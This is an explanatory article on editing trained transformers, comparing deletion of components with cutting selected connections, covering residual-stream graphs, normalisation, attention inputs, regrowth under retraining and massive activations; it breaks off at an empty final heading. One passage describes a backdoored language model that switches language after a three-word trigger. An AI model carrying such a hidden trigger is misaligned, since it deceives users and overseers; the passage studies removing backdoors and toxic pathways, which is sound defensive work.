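# Cutting off part of a trained neural network instead of deleting it

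## Regions, connections and the ways to disable part of a network

Researchers can sometimes trace an unwanted behaviour to one part of a trained neural network. An editor can then delete that part, usually by forcing its output to zero, or leave it running and block only the connections through which it causes the behaviour. The second approach has no settled name. The closest published method is targeted edge ablation, which Li, Davies and Nadeau proposed in *Circuit Breaking* (2023) for removing bad behaviours from language models and tested on toxic text.

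A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Small units called attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for the heads that cause toxic text. Its method includes extra training to separate the toxic signals in those heads from harmless linguistic ones, which suggests that the heads do more than produce insults. Suppose one of these heads feeds two heads in the next layer. One uses the signal to raise the probability of a slur, and the other uses it to make a verb agree with its subject. Deleting the original head would prevent the slur but damage the grammar. Blocking only its connection to the slur-producing head would prevent the slur and leave the grammar head's input unchanged.

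Whether real networks separate this neatly is an empirical question. It helps to define "connection", because its meaning in a language model isn't obvious.

### A transformer drawn as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention stage, in which several heads run in parallel, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token position separately. Some papers call the MLP block a feed-forward block.

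Each head and each MLP block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later components take their input from that sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They also pointed out that although programmers usually implement the heads of one layer as a single large matrix multiplication, this is mathematically equivalent to running each head independently and adding up the outputs.

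Write $I$ for the vectors that represent the input tokens, $A_{i,j}$ for the output of head $j$ in layer $i$, and $M_i$ for the output of that layer's MLP block. The residual stream after layer $i$ is

$$R_i = R_{i-1} + \sum_j A_{i,j} + M_i, \qquad R_0 = I.$$

Li and colleagues substitute this formula into itself until only individual outputs remain. The input to any head in layer $i$ then becomes

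$$S_i = I + \sum_{k<i}\Big(M_k + \sum_j A_{k,j}\Big).$$

Each earlier output is a separate term in the sum that a head receives as input, so a head in layer 1 contributes to the input of layer 12 in the same way as a head in layer 11 does. Every component therefore has an edge to every later one, however many layers separate them. An MLP block receives the same sum as the heads in its layer, plus the outputs of those heads. The model's final output depends on every component.

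GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, input and output make 158 nodes. These form 12,403 possible pairs, but heads in the same layer are not connected to each other, which rules out 792 pairs and leaves the 11,611 edges that Li and colleagues report. A head in the first layer has 145 outgoing edges, while a head in the last layer has only two, one to the final MLP block and one to the output, so an editor can cut a head's outgoing edges far more selectively early in the network than late.

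An edge in this drawing means that one component's output can affect another's input, though the effect may be small. Elhage and colleagues describe the strength of the link between two layers with "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. A head works in a small subspace, often 64 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands, so two heads can have an edge between them and barely interact. For simplicity, their account leaves out that each component rescales the sum to a standard size before using it. Because of this rescaling, removing one term changes the scale of the others.

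A network can be divided into larger or smaller components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list published work that uses whole layers, heads, single neurons and finer features. They split each head's input into query, key and value inputs, which together determine where the head attends and what it copies. The choice of components considerably affects how much computation is needed. The five models in Li and Subramani (2026), *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so there are about 700,000 pairs to consider with 1,188 components and about 60 billion with 350,208 neurons.

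### Nodes, regions, circuits and masks

When a network is drawn as a graph, a node is any unit of computation, and an edge means that one node's input depends on another node's output. A region is a set of nodes or weights that a person editing the network chooses to treat as one part. The network has no marked borders, so two researchers studying the same behaviour can reasonably pick different regions.

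A circuit is a subgraph identified by what it does. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used the word for a set of linked features in an image classifier together with the weights between them. Work on language models now mostly uses it for the subgraph responsible for a particular behaviour. Miller and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph that "(is alleged to)" implement the behaviour. The qualification matters because the subgraph's responsibility for the behaviour is a hypothesis that needs testing.

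A mask is a set of on/off switches over weights, neurons or edges. For edges it has a simple form. Let $v_a$ be the output of node $a$, let $\mu_a$ be some replacement value, and let $m_{ab}$ be the switch on the edge from $a$ to $b$. Node $b$ then receives

$$\sum_a \big[\, m_{ab}\,v_a + (1-m_{ab})\,\mu_a \,\big].$$

With the switch at 1 the true signal gets through, and with the switch at 0 the replacement arrives instead.

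### Deleting, cutting and patching

Deletion, or node ablation, sets $m_{ab}$ to 0 for every receiver $b$. A cut, or edge ablation, sets it to 0 only for chosen receivers. Miller and colleagues call node ablation the least specific kind of ablation, since it changes the input of everything downstream and may have unintended side effects. A cut directly changes fewer inputs, but its effects also spread. When $b$ receives a different input, its output changes, and so does the input of every component that depends on $b$.

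In a simple network whose nodes are individual neurons, each edge is a single weight, and cutting the edge means setting that weight to zero. In a transformer, no single weight connects two attention heads, which are linked only through the shared residual stream. Li and colleagues therefore cut edges while the model runs, by replacing one term in the sum that forms a component's input.

Patching overwrites some of a model's internal values during one run with values stored from a run on a different input. In a standard example described by Miller and colleagues, GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". A second prompt has the same structure but three unrelated names. If inserting a head's output from the second prompt into the run on the first weakens the model's preference for "Mary", the head was carrying information about the names.

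In the formula above, patching is a choice of $\mu_a$, while deletion and cutting are choices about which switches to turn off. The two choices are independent, and researchers patch both whole nodes and single edges. Miller and colleagues therefore treat patching as a kind of ablation, though they note that "ablation" normally suggests removing something and "patching" suggests swapping it. Researchers mostly use patching to measure what a component carries, and leave the model unedited afterwards.

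A researcher can intervene more finely still by isolating a whole path from input to output, so that a node's signal changes along one chain of edges and stays intact along the others. The number of such paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues leave them out of their experiments. Even for nodes and edges, "ablating the circuit" can mean quite different things in different papers, so a full description has to state how finely the graph divides the network, the replacement value, the token positions and the set of components affected.

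### What makes a region anomalous

The literature has no common definition of an anomalous region, and the phrase covers at least four situations.

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a deliberately harmless case, the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after a particular sequence of three Latin words. The region in this case is the set of heads that respond to the trigger. There is a separate literature on removing backdoors, mostly about masks.

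Pathways for unwanted text are another. Each neuron in an MLP block has a fixed "value vector", and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's current activation:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i.$$

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) identified value vectors in a language model that make toxic tokens more likely, which are still called "toxic vectors". Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, argue that the toxic region is better described as a subspace, a set of directions that the layers share, because vectors that look harmless individually can produce toxic output in combination. If they are right, part of what an editor wants to remove is not a node, and a diagram of heads and MLP blocks will not show its boundaries.

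The region may also be a store of knowledge. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies which found that models hold factual associations mainly in the MLP blocks of the middle layers, where editing the weights can change them. Someone who wants a model without certain dangerous knowledge would look there.

Finally, some regions are anomalous only in a statistical sense, which is not evidence of harm. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a few channels in which a handful of tokens produce values orders of magnitude above normal. These channels work much like built-in parameters of the model.

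### Polysemanticity

The main reason for cutting instead of deleting is that one component often has several unrelated functions, which researchers call polysemanticity. The classic example is a neuron in an image classifier, described by Olah and colleagues, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share, and concluded that it was not. The usual explanation is superposition. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) explains that models represent a vast number of concepts as combinations of neuron activations, so single neurons take part in many of them.

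Most attention heads also seem to have several roles. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found only 14 that seemed to have a single role. One head in the eleventh layer copies digits from earlier in the text (after "Image 5/", for example, it copies the 8 from an earlier "Image 2/8") and also helps complete the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. The estimate that about 90% of heads have several roles is rough, because it rests on people reading the ten most relevant features of each head and judging whether they belong together. But it would have to be very wrong for deleting a head to be a safe way to remove one function. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions disrupts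 all of them at once, and suggests that the problem gets worse in larger models.

Li and colleagues give this as an advantage of ablating edges, since they can then judge each path into and out of a component separately. But cutting an edge separates a component's functions by where its output goes, so it helps only if the wanted and unwanted functions leave by different edges, an assumption they do not dwell on and that need not hold. For example, Duan and colleagues show a neuron in a small Qwen3 model whose value vector promotes swear words when the activation is positive and code-like strings such as "response" and "assertFalse" when it is negative. Both effects can travel along the same edge to the output, so cutting that edge would block both.

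Polysemantic receivers cause similar trouble. Olah and colleagues observe that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single connection amounts to 25 that nobody can consider individually. The Gaperon backdoor shares components with ordinary behavior. Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten heads most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in ordinary choice of language. The overlap scores correspond to three to six shared heads, depending on the model and language. The researchers warn that naive ablation risks damaging general abilities. Cutting edges gives an editor finer control over a shared component, but the component still serves more than one function.

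### Efficacy and specificity

Any edit of this kind has to pass two tests. Efficacy is how far it removes the target behaviour, and specificity is how far it leaves everything else unchanged. Li and colleagues make both precise. They treat a behaviour as a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of examples on which the model $M$ has low loss, meaning that it predicts them well, with $\mathcal{L}(M,\mathcal{D})$ below some threshold $K$. An edited model $M^*$ has lost the behaviour if

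$$\mathcal{L}(M^*,\mathcal{D}) > K,$$

and the edit is specific if, for every behaviour $\mathcal{D}'$ that has no examples in common with $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\mathcal{L}(M^*,\mathcal{D}') \le \mathcal{L}(M,\mathcal{D}').$$

Neither condition is worth much alone. Scrambling all the weights would satisfy the efficacy condition easily, and doing nothing would satisfy the other. (The word "specificity" has a second use in this field. Li and Subramani apply it to circuits, and ask whether the circuit for one task differs from the circuits for other tasks.)

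The definition protects only behaviours that are completely separate from the target. A news report that quotes a slur shares some of its text with the toxic distribution, and the formula doesn't limit how much worse the model may become at writing one. Nobody can test every separate behaviour, so researchers use stand-ins. For their toxicity edit, Li and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web text, and again on web text that follows a toxic passage, because such an edit could easily destroy the model's ability to stay coherent after toxic input. Web text contains some toxic writing, and a successful edit should make the model slightly worse at predicting it, so a small rise in loss on web text doesn't always mean that the edit has damaged other behaviours.

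## When cutting connections differs from deletion

A cut sometimes produces exactly the same model as a deletion. Whether it does depends on which edges the editor cuts and on what the region outputs when it has no input. A simplified network is enough to work this out. Let a region take an input $u$ and compute $r=f(u)$, and call the later components that use this output its readers. Reader $i$ receives

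$$s_i + r,$$

where $s_i$ is the sum of everything else that reaches it. The model's final output counts as a reader too. The comparison of cases and the small numerical examples that follow are derivations from this setup, not published results.

### Outputs, inputs and single readers

Deletion sets $r$ to zero, so every reader receives only $s_i$. Cutting all of the region's outgoing edges and filling them with zeros also leaves every reader with only $s_i$, so the two edits give the same function. This holds even though some readers feed others, because the earliest reader receives the same input in both edited models and so produces the same output, and the same reasoning applies to each later component in turn. The two edits also match for replacement values other than zero, as long as the deletion and all the cut edges use the same value.

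A general version of this result exists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) shows that interventions on nodes are a special case of interventions on edges. An edge intervention can send conflicting values of one variable along different outgoing edges. If all the values are the same, it reduces to a node intervention. In the paper's example, if smoking harms the heart only through nicotine, switching to nicotine-free cigarettes removes smoking as a cause of heart disease and leaves its other effects in place. In medicine, the assumptions behind such estimates are usually untestable because they concern one patient under two conflicting treatments at once. The paper mentions logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception. The same applies to a neural network, since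 a program can store both values and send them to different parts of the network.

Deletion is one of many possible patterns of cuts. A region with $n$ outgoing connections allows $2^n$ such patterns. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 145 outgoing connections, so it allows about $4\times10^{43}$.

Cutting a region's incoming edges differs from deleting it because the region still runs. Its input is now all zeros, so it always outputs the constant $f(0)$. *Regression Identifiability and Edge Interventions in Linear Structural Equation Models* (2022) uses "node intervention" to mean fixing a variable and removing all the edges into it. Deletion and the input cut both do this to $r$, but deletion fixes it at 0 and the input cut fixes it at $f(0)$. The two edits are equivalent only if $f(0)=0$, for example when the region has no bias terms and its activation function maps zero to zero. Otherwise,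 the region becomes a fixed bias sent to every part of the network that reads its output, whatever the network's input.

If the editor cuts only some of the outgoing edges, the other readers still receive $s_i+r$, though $s_i$ can change if it includes the output of a reader whose edge was cut. These indirect effects make combined edits hard to predict. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports deleting components in order of importance until a model's prediction changed. For 11 to 28 percent of predictions, the change did not reliably persist as more components were deleted, because each deletion also altered what the remaining components computed.

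An editor can also apply a cut only on some inputs. Let $g(x)$ be 1 when a detector fires on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The chosen reader then receives

$$s_i + \big(1-g(x)\big)\,r,$$

so the cut acts as a gate. Wherever the detector stays silent, the model is exactly the original one, and any damage to other behaviour comes from false alarms. A deletion can be conditional in the same way, so the choice of inputs is separate from the choice of readers.

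*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of connections that depend on context. In the retina, one of its examples, a light-sensitive cell's type helps determine which cells it connects to. The framework establishes which connections exist before it computes any signals, because otherwise the connections and signals would depend on each other. Similarly, a gate in a neural network must be set before the component that reads through it runs, so its detector has to work from the prompt or from earlier layers.

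### A worked example

Suppose a region of the network takes an input $u$ and computes $f(u)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u+2)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If $u$ is −4, 0 or 4 with equal probability, the region outputs 0, 2 or 6, with an average of $8/3$. Deleting the region means that the parts of the network that use its output receive 0. Cutting its input sets $u$ to 0, so the region outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(0+2)=2$. Cutting all its outputs and replacing them with their average gives $8/3$. Replacing the *input* with its average, which is 0, gives 2 again, because the output for an average input is generally not the average output.

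Now add two readers that receive nothing except the region's signal. The harmful one outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-3)$ and the useful one outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-1)$.

| Edit | Harmful output for $u=-4,\,0,\,4$ | Useful output for $u=-4,\,0,\,4$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 5 |
| Delete the region | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cut the region's input, fill with zero | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Cut all outputs, fill with the average | 0, 0, 0 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |
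| Cut only the edge to the harmful reader, fill with zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 5 |

All four edits silence the harmful reader, but only the partial cut preserves the useful one. The other three make its output constant. No replacement value sent to both readers would fix this, because when $u=4$ the harmful reader is silent only if the signal is at most 3, and the useful reader is correct only if the signal is 6. Deleting the region only when $u=4$ fails for the same reason.

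The input cut can even make the model more harmful. If the harmful reader had a threshold of 1 instead of 3, the constant 2 would keep it active on every input, including $u=-4$, where the original model does no harm.

Deletion experiments may also fail to predict what a cut will do. Orujlu and colleagues compare a model that computes $x(y+z)$ with one that computes $xy+xz$. If an experimenter can set only the three inputs and observe only the result, the two models agree under every node intervention, so deleting nodes can't distinguish them. But the first model uses $x$ once and the second uses it twice. With $x=2$ and $y=z=1$, changing $x$ to 3 on a single edge gives 6 in the first model and 5 in the second. Setting that edge to zero, as a cut would, gives 0 and 2. The cut amounts to deleting $x$ in the first model but removes only half of the answer in the second.

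### Normalisation

Each transformer component rescales its input, which complicates the comparison. A reader divides the sum $s_i+r$ by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the sum's length. Suppose $S$ equals that length, with $s_i=(3,0)$ and $r=(0,4)$. The sum has length 5, so the reader receives $(0.6,\,0.8)$ after division. Without $r$, the sum has length 3 and the reader receives $(1,\,0)$. The surviving signal has grown by two thirds, although the edit did not change $s_i$. If the region partly cancelled the rest of the stream, removing it would instead make the sum longer and the surviving signal weaker.

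A partial cut confines this rescaling to the reader that loses the input, at least directly. Deletion rescales the input of every reader.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They replaced the output of single attention heads and tracked the logit of the correct next token, which is its score before the model converts scores to probabilities. For a head that feeds only the final output, the change in the logit is

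$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the edit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Small changes of scale matter because they multiply the whole logit. With a logit of 15, a lost contribution of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% rescaling has made up for more than half of the loss.

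One of the heads Rushing and Nanda studied is in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model in which each layer's attention and MLP blocks run side by side. The head therefore feeds only the final output, so deleting it is the same edit as cutting its only edge, and the measurements apply to both. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most, the ratio was above 1 for every token when they replaced its output with zero, for 98.75% when they used an average, and for 90.66% when they used a value from unrelated text. For another head in that layer, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair (the compensation that follows when a component is disabled) they observed in direct effects. They add that rescaling works the same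 way with RMSNorm, the variant of normalisation used in Llama models.

Deleting a component and cutting all its outputs remain equivalent when readers normalise their inputs, because each reader normalises the same sum in both cases. The two can differ when the model normalises outputs before adding them to the residual stream. Gemma 3, for example, sums the outputs of a layer's heads and normalises that sum before adding it. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) computes the scale from the complete sum and applies it to each head's share, so cutting all of a head's edges removes its share and leaves the others unchanged. Zeroing the head's raw output before normalisation changes the common scale, and therefore the contribution of every other head in the layer. In such a model, "deleting the head" can mean removing its output either before or after normalisation.

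### Queries, keys and values

An attention head uses its input for three purposes. Write $x_j$ for the normalised input at position $j$. The head's output at position $t$ is

$$W_O\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,W_V x_j,\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Qx_t)\cdot(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The query $W_Qx_t$ and the keys $W_Kx_j$ give each earlier position a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{tj}$ that add up to 1. The values $W_Vx_j$ are the content that the head carries from those positions. (The number $d$ is the length of a query, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream.)

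An edge into an attention head is three edges, one each to its query, key and value inputs. Cutting the query or key edge changes where the head attends, while cutting the value edge changes what it carries. The notes *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* illustrate the role of query and key edges with induction, where a model continues a repeated sequence. An earlier head marks how tokens relate to each other, and a later head uses the marks to find the token it should copy. Without the marks, the later head could still copy but couldn't find the right token.

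A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so cutting an edge to its query or key input shifts attention between tokens without reducing the total. Suppose a region marks a slur so that the slur scores 2 while the only other visible token scores 0. The head gives the slur about 88% of its attention. If an editor cuts the region's edge to the key input, both tokens score 0 and the slur still gets 50%, so the head keeps copying it at roughly half strength and copies more from the other token. If the editor cuts the edge to the value input instead, the slur keeps its 88%, and the head copies everything at that position except what the region wrote there. This may do little to block the slur if most of the information about it came from the token itself.

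The effects differ even more when a cut removes an entire input. An attention head without bias terms scores every position equally if it loses its whole query input, so it outputs the average of all their values, but it outputs zero if it loses its whole value input.

Published graphs differ in how finely they divide the inputs to attention heads. Li and colleagues count one edge for each pair of components, so a cut into a head blocks its query, key and value inputs together. They mention splitting these three inputs as a way to make the edit more precise. This would raise the number of edges in GPT-2 small from 11,611 to a calculated 32,491. Senthil Kumar instead treats each layer's attention stage as a single destination for edges, which leaves 2,041 edges in the same model. One cut in that graph removes a signal from the input of all twelve heads in a layer.

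### Making the cut

In a plain layered network, an editor cuts a connection by setting its weight to zero. To make neuron $b$ receive a constant $\mu_a$ in place of neuron $a$'s output, the editor also adds $w_{ba}\mu_a$ to the bias of $b$, where $w_{ba}$ is the original weight. Either way, the result is still an ordinary network and needs no special software. Li and colleagues tested their method on a network of this kind, a digit classifier with 50 hidden neurons and no attention heads, which would complicate the cut.

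Two attention heads are connected only through what Elhage and colleagues call a "virtual weight", which combines the output matrix $W_a$ of the sending head $a$ with the input matrix $W_b$ of the reading head $b$. Changing $W_a$ alters what every reader receives. Changing $W_b$ to block the directions in which $a$ writes also blocks whatever other components write in those directions. This overlap is hard to avoid because the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and each head can write to 64 of them, so the 12 heads of one layer are enough to fill it.

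In general, no change to $W_b$ can make the cut exactly, because the reader must still respond as before to every other component. If those components together write in all directions of the stream, this requirement fixes every entry of $W_b$. A partial cut between attention heads therefore needs extra computation each time the model runs.

To cut one connection, the program stores the region's output when it computes it. Before the chosen reader runs, the program copies the residual stream, subtracts the stored output from the copy, adds the replacement value, normalises the result and passes it to that reader alone. The reader then adds its output to the original stream, which still contains the region's output for all other readers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), for instance, replaces the sender's output with a learned constant vector,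 but only in the sum that forms the receiver's input.

Subtracting one head's output requires computing it separately, but standard software usually computes a whole layer's attention output at once. Senthil Kumar splits this output by passing each head's slice through the output matrix separately, and checks the split before cutting anything. With no edges cut, the summed head outputs matched those of the original attention blocks to within a relative error of $6\times10^{-7}$, and the final logits matched to within $6\times10^{-4}$. Without such a check, someone editing the network could mistake an error in the split for an effect of the cut.

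Cutting connections takes more computation than deletion because a head with its own separate input can't share the matrix multiplication that normally serves its whole layer. Miller and colleagues observe that finer interventions are generally harder to implement and take more computation to run. Deletion adds no computation at run time, and removing the component altogether saves some.

The difference also affects how an edited model can be distributed. A researcher can store the deletion of an attention head in the weights by zeroing the head's part of the output matrix. A partial cut between heads exists only in the program that runs the model, so anyone who loads the weights into standard software gets the uncut model.

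### What later training does to a cut

Developers often train a model further after editing it. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, so a weight they set to zero doesn't necessarily stay at zero.

Take a single unit with output $h=\phi(w\cdot x+b)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function, and let it send $vh$ to the next layer. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of that next layer. The gradients of the outgoing and incoming weights are

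$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=\delta h,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\delta\,v\,\phi'(w\cdot x+b)\,x.$$

*GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer et al., 2022) derives these equations in matrix form for the opposite task, adding neurons to a network without disturbing what it has learned. The same equations describe what happens after an editor zeroes the weights once and then trains the model with a ReLU unit.

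| Weights set to zero | Gradient of $v$ | Gradient of $w$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing only | $\delta h$ | 0 until $v$ moves | Can regrow |
| Incoming only, bias $b>0$ | $\delta b$ | $\delta v x$ | Can regrow |
| Incoming only, no bias | 0 | 0 in standard software | Dead |
| Both, bias $b>0$ | $\delta b$ | 0 until $v$ moves | Can regrow |
| Both, no bias | 0 | 0 | Dead |

Zeroing only the outgoing weights is the weakest of these edits. The unit still detects what it did before, so $h$ is non-zero, and $v$ starts to move as soon as training rewards the old behaviour. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) makes the same point about output layers, where a weight's update is proportional to the activation of the sending unit, so a zero weight can still change. In the worked example, the region outputs 6 when $u=4$. If an editor changes the weight of the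 edge to the harmful reader from 1 to 0, one training step on that input with $\delta=-1$ and a learning rate of 0.1 brings it back up to 0.6.

Regrowth is possible here but not certain. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) first gave new neurons zero outgoing weights and trained with a penalty that favours sparse networks. The new weights could not compete with the ones already trained, so they had to start at non-zero values instead. With the common penalty $\lambda|v|$, a zero weight stays at zero as long as the average of $\delta h$ is at most $\lambda$ in size.

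Zeroing both the incoming and outgoing weights of a bias-free unit blocks the gradients to both. The outgoing weight gets no gradient because the unit outputs zero, and the incoming weights get none because the outgoing weight is zero. The same is true of an attention head without biases if an editor zeroes both its value matrix and its output matrix. If a unit has a positive bias, its outgoing weight can regrow. The region in the worked example has a bias of 2, so it still outputs 2 when the weights on both sides are zero.

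For a bias-free ReLU unit, zeroing the incoming weights alone is usually equivalent to deletion, but only because standard software sets the slope of ReLU at exactly zero to 0. Mathematically, the slope there is undefined. Evci and colleagues changed it to 1 so that neurons in this state could learn.

A dead unit stays dead only while its weights are exactly zero. In *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier*, Temel (2026) proved a related result for soft decision trees, which send each input down every branch in varying proportions. If a developer deepens such a tree by splitting each leaf into two identical ones, the new branching points have a gradient of exactly zero and never learn. Momentum and adaptive step sizes don't help because they only accumulate or rescale a zero gradient, and weight decay doesn't help because it shrinks both leaves equally. On a dataset of handwritten digits, trees deepened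 this way reached 37% accuracy. When Temel made the new leaves slightly different from each other, accuracy rose to about 92%, and making the difference ten times larger gave nearly the same result. Similarly, small random incoming weights would make a zeroed ReLU unit respond to some inputs, and its outgoing weight would then have a gradient again.

A permanent mask is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the gradient. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes pruning as setting weights to zero "and not updating them anymore". If a mask blocks all of a unit's outputs, its incoming weights no longer affect the loss. According to *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), only the regularisation term still acts on those weights during retraining, and it shrinks them towards zero, so the unit disappears by itself. The paper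 says the same should happen to a unit that has lost all its inputs, but this requires $f(0)=0$. A unit with a positive bias still outputs a constant, and its outgoing weights can still be updated.

After a partial cut, the region doesn't deteriorate in this way. The components that still read from it pass gradients back, so training keeps it working and can also change how they use its signal. A permanent mask guarantees only that the masked edge stays closed. Relearning experiments are needed to test whether the behaviour returns by another route. For attention heads, the run-time cut acts as the mask, provided that the training program applies it too. Fine-tuning the stored weights in standard software, which doesn't apply the cut, starts with the edge open at its original strength, so the model doesn't need to relearn the behaviour.

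## What replaces the blocked signal

A component that loses one of its inputs still runs, so anyone who blocks a signal has to replace it with some value. Supplying nothing means supplying zero, which the component processes like any other value and which can do more damage than losing the signal itself. The clearest evidence comes from massive activations, a few extreme values that many language models produce internally.

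### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined the residual stream in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B. Of about 40,000 values, at most four were massive. The largest was around 2,000, roughly 10,000 times the median. The massive values always appeared in the same two channels, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

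The researchers then overwrote these few values in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. Replacing them with zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a score of 5.47 is about as uncertain as a choice between five or six equally likely tokens. Replacing each value with its average over 100 other texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity was 4.88 before the edit, 5,729 with zeros and 4.88 with averages.

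Replacing the values with their average works because they barely depend on the input. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so zero is about 18 standard deviations below what later layers normally receive.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on more than a dozen models and found that the damage from zeroing varies enormously. The table gives perplexity on the same kind of text.

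| Model | Unedited | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |

Replacing the values with their averages left every unedited figure in this table unchanged to two decimal places. In GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, even zeroing the values changed perplexity by less than 1%. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would break. It tended to be more harmful in models whose values rise sharply in the first few layers, stay flat and then fall sharply at the end, but there were exceptions.

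A model that survives zeroing at one layer may still depend on these channels. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) tested the effect of holding three massive channels at zero or at their median in every layer at once. The loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2, from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia-410m and from 3.2 to 14.1 in Llama-3-8B. Doing the same to random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. This edit is much stronger than overwriting a few values once, and the test used only eight text sequences, but it shows that GPT-2's tolerance of zeroing holds only for a particular edit.

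### A region that works as a fixed bias

Massive activations have their effect largely through attention. A head has to attend somewhere even when the text contains nothing useful for it to fetch, and many heads put most of their attention on the tokens with massive activations. If $C$ is the set of those tokens, a head's output at position $t$ splits into two sums:

$$\sum_{i\in C}\alpha_{ti}v_i+\sum_{i\notin C}\alpha_{ti}v_i .$$

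According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first sum acts as a constant bias because it is nearly the same at every position and for every text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with explicit biases built into its attention, massive activations did not form. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) presents this as a general property, but Owen and colleagues found that the remedy works in some models and not in others.

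In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues (a different group) trace the constancy to normalisation. When a few channels are enormous, dividing the vector by its length shrinks the other channels towards zero, so quite different tokens end up as almost the same vector. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Language modelling therefore doesn't require massive activations, although a model that has learned to use them may collapse without them. The exact constant isn't necessarily ideal either. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes an intervention that makes these tokens' internal states less uniform and improves performance on several tasks.

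A larger region can also act as a fixed bias. If its output is always close to some constant $b$, zeroing it may wreck the model, while replacing it with its average changes almost nothing. The later components depend on the constant, but they don't need the region to compute it. An editor who tried only zeroing would therefore call the region indispensable, even though a constant could replace it, and one who tried only averaging would call it irrelevant. Searching for anomalous regions by looking for unusually large activations is also likely to turn up these constants first.

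### Four replacement values

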